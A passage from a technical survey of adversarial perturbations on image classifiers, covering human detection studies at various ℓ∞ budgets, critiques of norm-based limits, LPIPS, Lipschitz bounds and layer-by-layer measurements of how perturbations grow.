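Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, ran one of the few trials that tested several budgets on the same images. They recruited 330 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and showed each person ten 224×224-pixel photographs of birds, each in five versions: unaltered, and attacked at ℓ∞ 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants judged whether each of the 50 images contained a perturbation. Beforehand, they saw one example at 8/255 and one at 1/255, each beside a clean image, so they knew what to look for and how faint it could be.

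People were poor at spotting perturbations of 1/255 and 2/255, and they missed almost all of the faintest ones. They flagged most of the attacked images at 4/255 and above, and over 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that attacks at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as successful, and that smaller perturbations are more dangerous when a human operator is watching.

The 80% is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate, which Redgrave and Czajka plot but do not state as a number. Four in five photographs contained a perturbation, so a participant who always answered "perturbed" would catch every attack and be right 80% of the time. If people's impressions of clean and attacked images follow normal curves of equal width, catching 80% of attacks corresponds to an AUROC of 0.93 with 10% false alarms, but only 0.78 with 40%. Each participant also saw every bird five times, which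 may have helped them compare versions from memory. The paper does not report viewing time, screen size or viewing distance.

Another trial found lower detection rates at the same budgets. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes noise that protects photographs from being imitated by image generators. In its user study with faces, people detected the noise 60.8% of the time at 8/255 and 35% at 4/255. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) also cites a user study as evidence that its perturbations are hard to detect. One reason may be that the attack's average change per value was 0.023, below its budget of 8/255, or 0.031.

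People's answers also depend on the question they are asked. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) asked 130 people to label single images as "natural and realistic" or "not natural or realistic". They labelled PGD images with a budget of 16 grey levels "natural and realistic" 77.3% of the time. This result doesn't contradict the trial with birds, because someone may see grain in a photograph and still find it natural.

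Sen and colleagues measured the threshold directly by having participants press an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation in steps until the image first looked different from the original. Participants could return to the clean image at any time. The images showed a panda, a macaw and a cat at 299×299 pixels, and 42 of the 68 participants passed the attention checks. For FGSM on the panda, the median ℓ1 norm at the threshold was 1,068,581 on the 0 to 255 scale, an average of about 4 grey levels for each of the image's 268,203 values. For PGD on the macaw, the median ℓ2 norm was 1,049, equivalent to changing every value by about 2 grey levels.

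These results support a rough scale for ℓ∞ attacks on images of about 224 to 299 pixels a side. A change of 1/255 is nearly invisible, 4/255 is near the threshold of visibility for someone looking for it, and 8/255 is often visible but far from always. The scale doesn't carry over to a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image, where the screen may enlarge each pixel into a block. It also doesn't apply to people who have seen no examples and don't expect an attack, since they would probably notice less.

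*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that perturbations built to transfer between networks also influenced what people saw when they had little time to look. People who see an image only briefly may therefore misread it as well as miss the perturbation.

Some researchers now screen their observers. *How Real Is Real?* (2024) proposes a 13-minute online trial that begins with a colour-blindness test, because colour-blind observers may miss colour changes. Participants must then identify the modified image in at least five of six practice pairs. In the main part, they rate each image from −100 (certainly unmodified) to +100 (certainly modified), which records both their decision and their confidence.

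### Equal norms, unequal visibility

A norm could measure visibility if perturbations of equal norm were equally easy to see. Sen and colleagues devised a test that covers every norm of the form (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) at once. If a perturbation changes s values by the same amount a, its norm is a·s^(1/p). Two patterns with the same s and a therefore have the same norm for every p, and if any of these norms measured visibility, people would notice both patterns at the same a.

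When the pattern changed 288 red values scattered across the cat image, the median participant noticed it at 62 grey levels. When it changed 288 red values around the cat's eyes, the median fell to 37. Colour also mattered. On the panda, people noticed a change to all three colours of 96 pixels at 31 grey levels, but a change to only the red of 288 pixels at 57.5. No p-norm can account for these differences. The 3-norm came closest to matching the participants' thresholds, but it matched them only roughly.

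In the same experiment, how visible a perturbation was to people poorly predicted its effect inside a network. Sen and colleagues took the macaw images that participants had judged just noticeably different and measured how far each one shifted the activations in the last hidden layer of Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier. The median ℓ2 distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for PGD, more than seven times as large.

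In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018), Sharif, Bauer and Reiter tested whether a small norm guarantees that people still see the same object. They divided 399 people among three studies, one per norm, and asked them to name the digit or object in each image. Within each study, one group saw clean images, another saw images altered to fool only the network, and a third saw images with perturbations of similar norm designed to mislead people as well. For ℓ0, a team member made this third set by hand in a photo editor. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞, an algorithm lowered the images' SSIM, a similarity score that compares brightness, contrast and local structure.

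| Limit and images | Correct on clean images | Correct on ordinary attacks | Correct on images made to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 5% of pixels, MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2 6, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞ 0.1, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The ℓ0 result is the most striking because changing a few well-placed pixels can turn one digit into another. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results are less relevant to current practice because they use larger perturbations than usual. An ℓ2 norm of 6 is twelve times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that lower limits might make it impossible to mislead people.

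A large norm doesn't guarantee a visible change either. Sharif and colleagues give two examples of 32×32 images that look much the same after a slight shift or rotation. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, and the largest change was at least 0.87 on the 0 to 1 scale. Networks hardened against ℓ∞ attacks still fail on small rotations and shifts, as *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) points out.

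### What the norms are for

Defenders of norms can accept all of this, because they need a norm mainly to guarantee that the correct label stays the same. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, calls norms convenient to implement and to study mathematically, but considers some better than others at preserving labels. Leaving out the 1s, the closest pair of differently labelled MNIST digits in ℓ1 is a 7 and a 9, with an ℓ1 distance of 19.9, an ℓ2 distance of 3.21 and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.996. Changing every pixel of the 7 by 0.25 leaves it readable, but moves it an ℓ1 distance of 196 and an ℓ2 distance of 7, further than the 9 is from the original 7. Goodfellow prefers ℓ∞ because it is the only one of the three that places the altered 7 closer to the original than the 9, at a distance of 0.25.

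A norm is also exact, so two laboratories that use the same ε and pixel scale are testing the same set of images. Croce and colleagues could rank dozens of defended networks in RobustBench only because all of them were tested under the same limit. A norm also makes proofs possible. For example, arithmetic shows that no ℓ∞ change below 1/7 can alter the class assigned by the two-input classifier in the previous section. Nobody can prove a comparable statement about "every change that people would miss", because that set has no known formula.

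Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object to the assumption that an attacker needs to stay close to an original image. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need altered images that people can't distinguish from the originals, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers are on the attacker's side. A spammer can compose an image from scratch. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. A less noticeable change may help some attackers escape blame or continue for longer, but they can try a more obvious one if it fails.

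The objection is strong against claims that a network is secure if it resists ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, but weaker against using the norm as a minimum test, which is the use Carlini and colleagues defended in 2019.

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) call the standard budget of ℓ∞ 8/255 unrealistically strong. Their evidence is that simple automatic detectors catch nearly all such attacks, and they ran no trial with people. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites similar criticism as a reason for testing classifiers with FGSM and PGD instead of AutoAttack.

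Removing the norm limit has not made attacks harder to see. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected more than 30,000 ratings of images from attacks without a norm limit, and people could easily tell these images from authentic ones. Earlier papers had described attacks of this kind as imperceptible.

### A distance based on a network's activations

The best-known alternative to pixel norms is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. It compares two images by the activations they produce in a neural network. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use a version without learned weights. At each position in a layer, the network outputs one number per channel, and LPIPS scales these numbers to an ℓ2 length of 1. It then divides everything in the layer by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers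 don't dominate, and joins all the layers into one long vector φ(x). The distance is

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

In a layer with two channels, activations of (3, 4) at some position become (0.6, 0.8), and so do activations of (6, 8), so doubling them has no effect. If the perturbation changes (3, 4) to (4, 3), the result becomes (0.8, 0.6), which is 0.28 away from (0.6, 0.8). The layer contributes 0.28 to the distance if this happens at every position, and 0.14 if it happens at a quarter of them.

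Laidlaw and colleagues checked LPIPS against 14,000 judgements of 2,800 image pairs. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and the other image for a second, then decided whether they were the same. They wrongly called 4.1% of identical pairs different. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, LPIPS based on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. The correlation for ℓ2 distance was much lower. The 0.94 correlation is between averages for groups of images, so it is weak evidence of how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice one perturbation in one image.

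The best small step follows the gradient g of the loss under an ℓ2 budget, but under an LPIPS budget it follows (JᵀJ)⁻¹g, where J describes how φ responds to each pixel. The LPIPS step favours changes that raise the loss while hardly moving the activations that LPIPS compares. The exact step and the projection back into the budget both take too much computation, so Laidlaw and colleagues approximate them. In one variant, they compute the distance from the activations of the classifier under attack. The budget then directly limits the change inside that network, which probably leaves a detector less to find there than an ℓ∞ attack would.

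The distance measure used to limit attacks during training also affects which attacks a network withstands. Laidlaw and colleagues tested networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five attacks: ℓ∞, ℓ2, JPEG-based changes, small warps and recolouring. A network trained on ℓ∞ attacks withstood all five on 0.5% of images, one trained on ℓ2 attacks on 12.3%, and one trained on LPIPS attacks on 32.5%, although it had trained on none of the five. The LPIPS-trained network was less accurate than the ℓ∞-trained one against ℓ∞ attacks alone (45.0% compared with 55.7%) and on clean images (72.6% compared with 81.7%). Their strongest LPIPS attack still reduced the LPIPS-trained network's accuracy to 2.4%.

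*RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports LPIPS alongside ordinary ℓ∞ budgets. The average LPIPS was 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. At 8/255 the standard deviation was 0.07, nearly as large as the average, so the same ε distorted some images far more than others. *RAID* does not call its perturbations imperceptible at any of these budgets, because a low LPIPS means only that the measured distortion is low.

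## What theory predicts about a small change passing through many layers

The theory of how far a small perturbation moves a network's activations begins with a single neuron.

### One neuron

A neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels, like the linear classifiers described earlier. If its n weights all have size m, a sign step of ε that matches each change to the sign of its weight shifts the sum by εmn. If the signs of the changes are random, the shift averages zero and has a standard deviation of εm√n. The aligned perturbation therefore has √n times the typical effect of the random one, although both have the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms.

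A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √n is about 55. With ε = 8/255 and weights of size 0.02, the aligned perturbation shifts the sum by 1.93, while a random one typically shifts it by 0.035. The ratio between these shifts is √n, which is 28 for an MNIST digit and 388 for an ImageNet image at the usual resolution. If the weights differ in size, the ratio is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is somewhat smaller. For normally distributed weights, it is about 0.8√n, or 44 for CIFAR-10.

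Training on random noise therefore does little to protect a network from an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on images in which every pixel had been moved up or down by ε at random, and it misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images at ℓ∞ 0.25. A network trained without the noise misclassified 89.4%, and one trained on FGSM images misclassified 17.9%. They argue that a whole network responds to small changes much as a single neuron does, because designers make networks easier to train by choosing functions, such as ReLU, that are linear over wide ranges.

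### A tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin (2016) argue in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the formula εmn does not imply that larger images are easier to attack, because the clean image's contribution to the sum also grows with n. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, the ratio of the shift to the original sum stays constant.

They tested this on MNIST 3s and 7s, which they enlarged from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels. At each size they trained a linear classifier and measured the ℓ2 length a perturbation needed to make it misclassify 99% of the digits. The length rose from 4.6 to 31, but the larger images had 51 times as many pixels, so the typical change per pixel was about 0.16 at both sizes. The extra pixels had not made the classifier easier to fool.

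Tanay and Griffin also built a classification problem with 10,000-pixel images and no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half from black through grey to white, which produces a genuine image of the other class.

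The objection shows that having many pixels doesn't by itself make a linear classifier vulnerable. It doesn't affect the comparison between aligned and random perturbations, since both act on the same image.

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation concerns the angle of the boundary between two classes. Images vary greatly in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. The simplest boundary lies halfway between the average images of the two classes, at right angles to the line joining them. A classifier can tilt this boundary along a direction in which the images barely vary and still keep nearly every image on its original side, but the tilt brings the boundary closer to all of them. If an image is at distance 1 from the untilted boundary and has no component in the direction of the tilt, a tilt of θ reduces the distance to cos θ, which is 0.16 at 81°.

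They calculated that such a tilt has little effect on ordinary accuracy. For normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.000001 in the other, increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of images. In their experiments, strong regularisation (pressure during training towards simpler solutions) pulled the boundary back towards the upright position, while weak regularisation let it tilt to fit the training images more closely.

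This mathematics covers linear classifiers, and it is less certain that it extends to deep networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt, so that the perturbations that fool an adversarially trained network stay closer to the kinds of change found among real images.

### The largest possible shift at each layer

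Write h_l(x) for the activations of layer l, and Δ_l = h_l(x + δ) − h_l(x) for the shift that a perturbation causes there. Let s_l be the largest singular value of the layer's weight matrix W_l, which is the greatest factor by which that matrix can lengthen any vector. Szegedy and colleagues used it to bound the shift:

1. Both images receive the same biases, so the biases cancel, and the difference before ReLU is W_lΔ_{l−1}.
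2. The length of this difference is at most s_l‖Δ_{l−1}‖₂.
3. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so it cannot lengthen the difference.

Each layer therefore multiplies the shift by at most s_l. Starting from an ℓ2 budget of ε at the pixels, this gives

‖Δ_l‖₂ ≤ ε · s₁ · s₂ · … · s_l

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the starting length is at most ε√n.

Modest per-layer factors compound quickly. If every layer multiplied the shift's length by 1.5, ten layers would multiply it by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 would become a shift of length 29. With a factor of 0.9 per layer, 35% of the original length would remain after ten layers.

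Szegedy and colleagues computed upper limits for the eight weight layers of AlexNet:

| Layer | Greatest factor | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 193 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | 1,440 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 | 15,900 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,500 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,000 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 793,000 |

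The products leave out any normalisation layers. A small enough bound proves that no adversarial example exists within the budget. Szegedy and colleagues point out that a large bound doesn't show whether one exists, because the network may never come near it. A layer whose largest singular value is below 1 must shrink every incoming shift, but a layer whose largest singular value exceeds 1 can amplify some shifts and shrink others. Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026) overlook this in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* when they write that a layer amplifies the incoming shift if that value exceeds 1.

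Newer architectures need different formulas. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews the bounds for networks with skip connections, where a block outputs its own input plus a computed term, x + φ(x). If φ lengthens differences by a factor of at most s, the block lengthens them by a factor of at most 1 + s. A block whose φ halves every difference can therefore still lengthen differences by a factor of 1.5, the same as in the example above. Self-attention, the central operation of transformer networks, has finite bounds only for inputs of limited size, because its sensitivity grows with the size of the input.

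### The likely shift for a given image

The bound is a single number for all images and all directions of attack. A more specific estimate uses the *Jacobian* of layer l, the matrix J_l(x) whose entries give the rate at which each activation changes with each pixel. For a small perturbation,

Δ_l ≈ J_l(x)δ

Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, derive this by replacing each layer with its linear approximation and multiplying the results:

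J_l = D_l W_l · D_{l−1} W_{l−1} · … · D₁ W₁

Each D is a diagonal matrix of the activation function's slopes for the image in question. With ReLU, the slope is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, so inactive neurons pass nothing on.

The estimate is linear in ε. If the perturbation's direction stays the same, doubling its length doubles the estimated shift at every layer. In a ReLU network, the estimate is exact until the perturbation switches some neuron on or off, and it becomes less reliable as more neurons switch. An attack such as PGD may also find a different direction at each budget, so even in a linear network the shift could fail to be proportional to ε. Balda and colleagues mention another exception, which occurs when the Jacobian maps a perturbation to zero. The first-order estimate is then zero too, and any shift comes from the curvature that the estimate ignores.

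### Why the bound is usually loose

If one two-neuron layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, the pair leaves every shift unchanged as long as all the neurons are switched on. But each layer has a largest singular value of 2, so the bound allows the pair to lengthen a shift by a factor of 4. With five such pairs in a row, the bound grows to 1,024 while the true factor remains 1.

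Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, show that this difficulty is general. The network reaches the bound only if the output of each layer's most-stretched direction lines up with the direction that the next layer stretches most, which tends not to happen in practice. *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) makes the same point about the derivatives of successive layers. In an idealised case, where these directions are random and each layer stretches only one direction appreciably, Scaman and Virmaux find that each activation layer between two weight layers reduces the bound by a factor of about π, so the original bound for five weight layers is about 100 times too large. They treat this as the best improvement their method could give, because real layers stretch several directions.

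*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the product also does not use the fact that ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1. The product would be the same for any activation function that never increases the difference between two inputs. Computing the exact maximum is impractical for large networks. Scaman and Virmaux proved that the problem is NP-hard even with two layers, so no known efficient method always works.

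*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) compares the product bound with the largest stretch computed from the Jacobian on actual images. For ResNet50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, the product bound was larger by about 40 orders of magnitude. The true maximum lies between the two, and the paper's other tests suggest that it is close to the Jacobian figure. For a small classifier with only two inputs, the Jacobian on the training points gave 136, the product bound gave 389, and a search over a million points covering the whole input space found a maximum of 144. For the smaller ResNet18, Khromov and Singh mixed the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobians to look for larger values, and the values less than doubled.

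Even the largest Jacobian describes only the most sensitive image and the worst direction, so a typical attacked image may shift much less. The product of singular values is useful for proofs, but it predicts a perturbation's growth poorly, so the actual growth from layer to layer has to be measured.

Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues (2023), in *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the overall effect at the last layer before the softmax. They divided the relative change in that layer's output by the relative change in the image:

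κ = (‖Δ_L‖/‖h_L(x)‖) / (‖δ‖/‖x‖)

On 16,500 ImageNet images attacked with DeepFool, κ averaged 102 for AlexNet and 117 for VGG-19, a deeper network. Amplification varied widely between images, with κ ranging from 12 to 651 for AlexNet and from 16 to 825 for VGG-19. For random perturbations of the same size, κ averaged below 2 for AlexNet and about 3 for VGG-19. A perturbation in a chosen direction therefore still has a much larger effect than a random one after many layers, but the ratio of roughly 40 to 50 is well below the 388 from the single-neuron calculation. One likely reason is that these networks have 1,000 outputs, so a random perturbation that isn't aligned with the weights behind one output will still affect others.

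### How error rates depend on a small budget

If the logits respond linearly to a perturbation, we should be able to predict how many images an attack will fool at each ε. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues derived this prediction in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) and tested it on networks ranging from linear models to the best ImageNet classifiers of the time. They measured *adversarial error*, the accuracy a network loses under attack, and gave ε on the 0 to 255 scale.

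In more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks with ε below 50, the first class to overtake the predicted one was the class with the second-highest logit. Let G be the gap between the two highest logits, and suppose each unit of perturbation narrows it by r. The smallest successful perturbation is then G/r, and the error rate for perturbations of size at most ε is the share of images whose gap is below rε.

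The prediction therefore depends on how many images have nearly tied logits. Cubuk and colleagues showed that if the logits were independent random numbers, small gaps of every size between them would be about equally common. If 2% of images had a gap below 0.1, about 4% would have a gap below 0.2, so doubling a small ε should double the error. Real logits aren't independent, but the measured gaps followed nearly the same pattern.

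For most attacks, the measured errors also grew roughly in proportion to ε. They fitted Aεᴮ, where a B of 1 means exact proportionality, and B was between 0.9 and 1.3 for FGSM, its ℓ2 version and PGD. This held for adversarially trained networks, and even for a network that had memorised MNIST digits with randomly shuffled labels, where B was 1.2. The exception was a one-step attack towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. Its B was between 1.8 and 2.5, so halving ε reduced the error to between 29% and 18% of its previous value.

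Cubuk and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are common because so many images have small gaps, not because networks are deep or images have many pixels. Their analysis explains the curve's shape well, but its steepness still depends on r, which comes from the Jacobian. A network that amplifies perturbations more will therefore lose accuracy at a smaller ε.

Error grows in proportion to ε only over a short range. On ImageNet this range ended at an ε of about 0.2, a fifth of one grey level, where the networks had already lost between 10 and 25 percentage points of accuracy. Beyond that, the error levelled off. In a 32-layer CIFAR-10 network, the proportional range extended to a full grey level. An 8-bit image can't store a change of 0.2, and the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 is twenty times larger, so the proportional law is of little use for predicting error at the budgets in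 most detection tests. Defences may also work in only one range. Training on one-step attacks helped at an ε between 0.2 and 32, but made little difference below 0.2.

Once the error rate has levelled off, raising the perturbation budget causes few additional errors. The perturbation still grows with the budget, so it may leave a larger trace in the activations.

### From a large shift to a detectable one

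A detector cannot measure Δ_l because it receives only one version of the image. It must instead test whether the activations are unusual compared with those of clean images, which vary widely.

In an idealised case, a detector computes one score per image from some layer. Clean and attacked scores follow normal curves of the same width, but the attacked mean is d standard deviations higher. In units of that standard deviation, the score of a random attacked image minus that of a random clean one has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which equals Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

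| Separation d | AUROC | Attacks caught with 1% false alarms | Attacks caught with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 3% | 13% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% | 26% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 64% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 99% |

These figures are illustrative, not measurements of any network. If the shift were proportional to ε and d were 0.5 at a budget of 2/255, the four rows would correspond to budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. The AUROC would rise quickly and then flatten near 1, even though the shift doubled with each row. At 8/255, a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 would still miss nearly two thirds of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%.

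Because d is the shift divided by the spread of clean scores, an attack can be easier to detect in a layer where it causes a smaller shift. Suppose an attack moves the score in a late layer by 10, where clean scores have a standard deviation of 20, and moves the score in an early layer by 1, where the standard deviation is 0.25. The late layer has a d of 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.64, while the early layer has a d of 4 and an AUROC of 0.998. Amplification alone doesn't increase d, since a layer that triples every difference triples both the attack's shift and the spread of clean scores.

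Dividing the shift by the size of the clean activations does not solve the problem, because activations can be large without varying much. If their length averages 100 with a standard deviation of 1, an attack that adds 3 to the length changes it by only 3%, but that is three standard deviations. Maheshwari and colleagues use this ratio, and Nasir and colleagues use a similar one at each hidden layer to find vulnerable layers in a small network that classifies internet traffic.

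How easily a shift can be detected depends as much on its direction as on its length. Suppose clean activations vary independently in two directions, with a standard deviation of 10 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and an attack shifts them by 5 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Nearly all of the shift's length is in the first direction, but d, the shift divided by the standard deviation, is only 0.5 there, compared with 3 in the second. The best weighted combination of the two has a d of √(0.5² + 3²), or about 3.04, so almost all the evidence of the attack comes from the smaller shift.

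In the last layers, even a large shift may not make the activations unusual if it moves them to where those of clean images from another class normally lie.

Boundary tilting can make a smaller perturbation far easier to detect than a larger one, provided that the detector knows which direction to check. In Tanay and Griffin's example with variances of 1 and 0.000001, suppose an image lies at a distance of 1 from the upright boundary. If the boundary is tilted by 81°, the shortest successful perturbation has a length of only 0.16, but nearly all of it lies in a direction in which clean images have a standard deviation of 0.001. The attack therefore moves the image by about 150 standard deviations in that direction. With the upright boundary, the attacker needs a perturbation about six times as long, but it moves the image by only one standard deviation. In real images, the low-variance directions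 probably differ from one image to the next, which makes them harder to find. If adversarial training does remove the tilt, attacks on adversarially trained networks may be harder to detect for their size than attacks on standard ones.

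## Measurements of clean and attacked images compared layer by layer

Singular values limit how much a perturbation can grow inside a network, but researchers have to measure how much it actually grows. They run a clean image and its attacked version through the same network and compare the activations at each layer. The results depend heavily on the unit of comparison, because layers differ in the number and typical size of their activations. A distance of 5 may be large in one layer and small in the next.

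### Distances scaled to each layer

One solution is to compare the attack's effect with the ordinary differences between images. Steinberg and Munro (2022), in *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks*, do this with a *normalised distance*. They divide the distance between an image's clean and attacked activations at a layer by the average distance between the activations of two different clean images at that layer. A value of 0.2 means the attack moved the activations a fifth of that average distance. They calculate the normalised distance with both Euclidean distance and cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, not their lengths.

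Their network was a ResNet-18 that classified 92.67% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They recorded activations at ten points between the pixels and the predicted class. They attacked the correctly classified images with FGSM and the basic iterative method, both with an ℓ∞ bound of 3/255, and with the ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack. They analysed only the successful attacks.

For all three attacks, the average normalised distance mostly grew with depth, although it fell between the last hidden layer and the logits. The basic iterative method produced the smoothest growth. With FGSM, the distance jumped between the logits and the probabilities. The Carlini–Wagner attack changed the hidden layers least, and its jump came at the last step, from the probabilities to the predicted class. We should expect this from a minimum-size attack, because it produces a near-tie, moving the probabilities only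 about halfway from one class to the other.

Other measurements show different patterns. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forests* (2019) reports that the relative ℓ2 distance in AlexNet and VGG-16 grew slowly in the first and last layers, and fastest in some of the layers between. *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs* (2019) compared original images with attacked images that had passed through a denoiser. In most of the networks, Euclidean distance rose sharply in the final layer while cosine distance fell to almost zero, which suggests that the outputs had changed in length but hardly in direction. ResNet V2-50 showed the opposite pattern.

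### Neuron sensitivity at eight budgets

The most detailed measurements across budgets come from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*. They treat each channel of a layer as one neuron with an output at every position in the image. A neuron's *sensitivity* is the average absolute change in those outputs between the clean and attacked versions, averaged again over many images. To compare layers, they use a *sensitivity ratio*, which divides the total absolute change by the total absolute size of the clean outputs:

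‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₁ / ‖F(x)‖₁

If a neuron outputs 2 and 4 for a clean image and 3 and 2 for the attacked one, its sensitivity on that image is 1.5 and its ratio is 3/6, or 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, one standard and one adversarially trained at ℓ∞ 8. They attacked both using PGD with ℓ∞ budgets from 1 to 8, all on the 0 to 255 scale. The budgets had very different effects on the two networks' accuracy:

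| Network | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.1% | 20.6% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 85.1% | 72.2% | 57.5% | 44.9% | 37.2% |

Under attack, the average sensitivity ratio grew from one convolutional layer to the next, and it grew faster in the standard network. The ratios for the last four convolutional layers, and for the ReLU after each, were:

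| Layer | Standard, ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | Adversarially trained, ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 10 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1.18 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| ReLU 10 | 2.14 | 4.48 | 7.08 | 9.96 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 1.54 | 2.52 |
| Convolution 11 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 1.14 | 1.42 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| ReLU 11 | 4.26 | 5.84 | 7.63 | 9.12 | 0.68 | 1.12 | 1.89 | 3.22 |
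| Convolution 12 | 0.83 | 1.09 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| ReLU 12 | 5.43 | 20.60 | 19.24 | 20.59 | 0.48 | 1.08 | 2.37 | 4.05 |
| Convolution 13 | 1.08 | 1.48 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| ReLU 13 | 7.36 | 11.11 | 15.06 | 15.83 | 0.82 | 1.78 | 4.03 | 8.24 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that sensitivity rises with ε in every layer. This holds for all the convolutional layers in the table, but not quite for the standard network's last two ReLU layers. ReLU 12 reached 20.6 at ε = 2 and then fluctuated between 17 and 21, and ReLU 13 fell slightly between ε = 6 and ε = 7. Sensitivity also grows with depth, except between convolutions 12 and 13 of the adversarially trained network, where the ratio fell at every budget.

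The two networks also responded differently to larger budgets. In the adversarially trained network, raising ε from 1 to 8 multiplied the ratio at convolution 13 by 6, which is not far from proportional. In the standard network, the same increase multiplied it by only 1.7. The ratio levelled off less in earlier layers, growing by a factor of 2.5 at convolution 10. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the intermediate layers remove noise.

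The measure itself may account for some of this. The difference between two vectors can't exceed the sum of their sizes, so the ratio can exceed 2 only if the attacked outputs are larger than the clean ones. At convolution 13 the standard network's average ratio was already 1.08 at ε = 1, so an eightfold increase would have required attacked outputs much larger than the clean ones. The Jacobian estimate from the previous section also predicts proportional growth only while few neurons switch on or off. This attack had changed most of the predictions by ε = 2, so it had probably switched many neurons by then.

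#### The claim about ReLU

In every case, the ratio jumped at the ReLU and fell again at the next convolution. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ReLU layers amplify the error and convolutional layers reduce it. But ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the ratio more likely jumps because ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, which makes the clean outputs in the denominator much smaller.

Suppose a neuron outputs −3 and 0.1 for the clean image, and −2 and 0.4 for the attacked one. The absolute changes sum to 1.3 and the absolute clean outputs sum to 3.1, so the ratio is 0.42. After ReLU, the clean outputs are 0 and 0.1 and the attacked outputs are 0 and 0.4, so the total change falls to 0.3 but the ratio rises to 3. Neurons with outputs near zero on clean images can therefore dominate an average of these ratios, which may also be why the ReLU rows are irregular. The convolutional rows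 are a better guide to growth with depth.

#### Which neurons react

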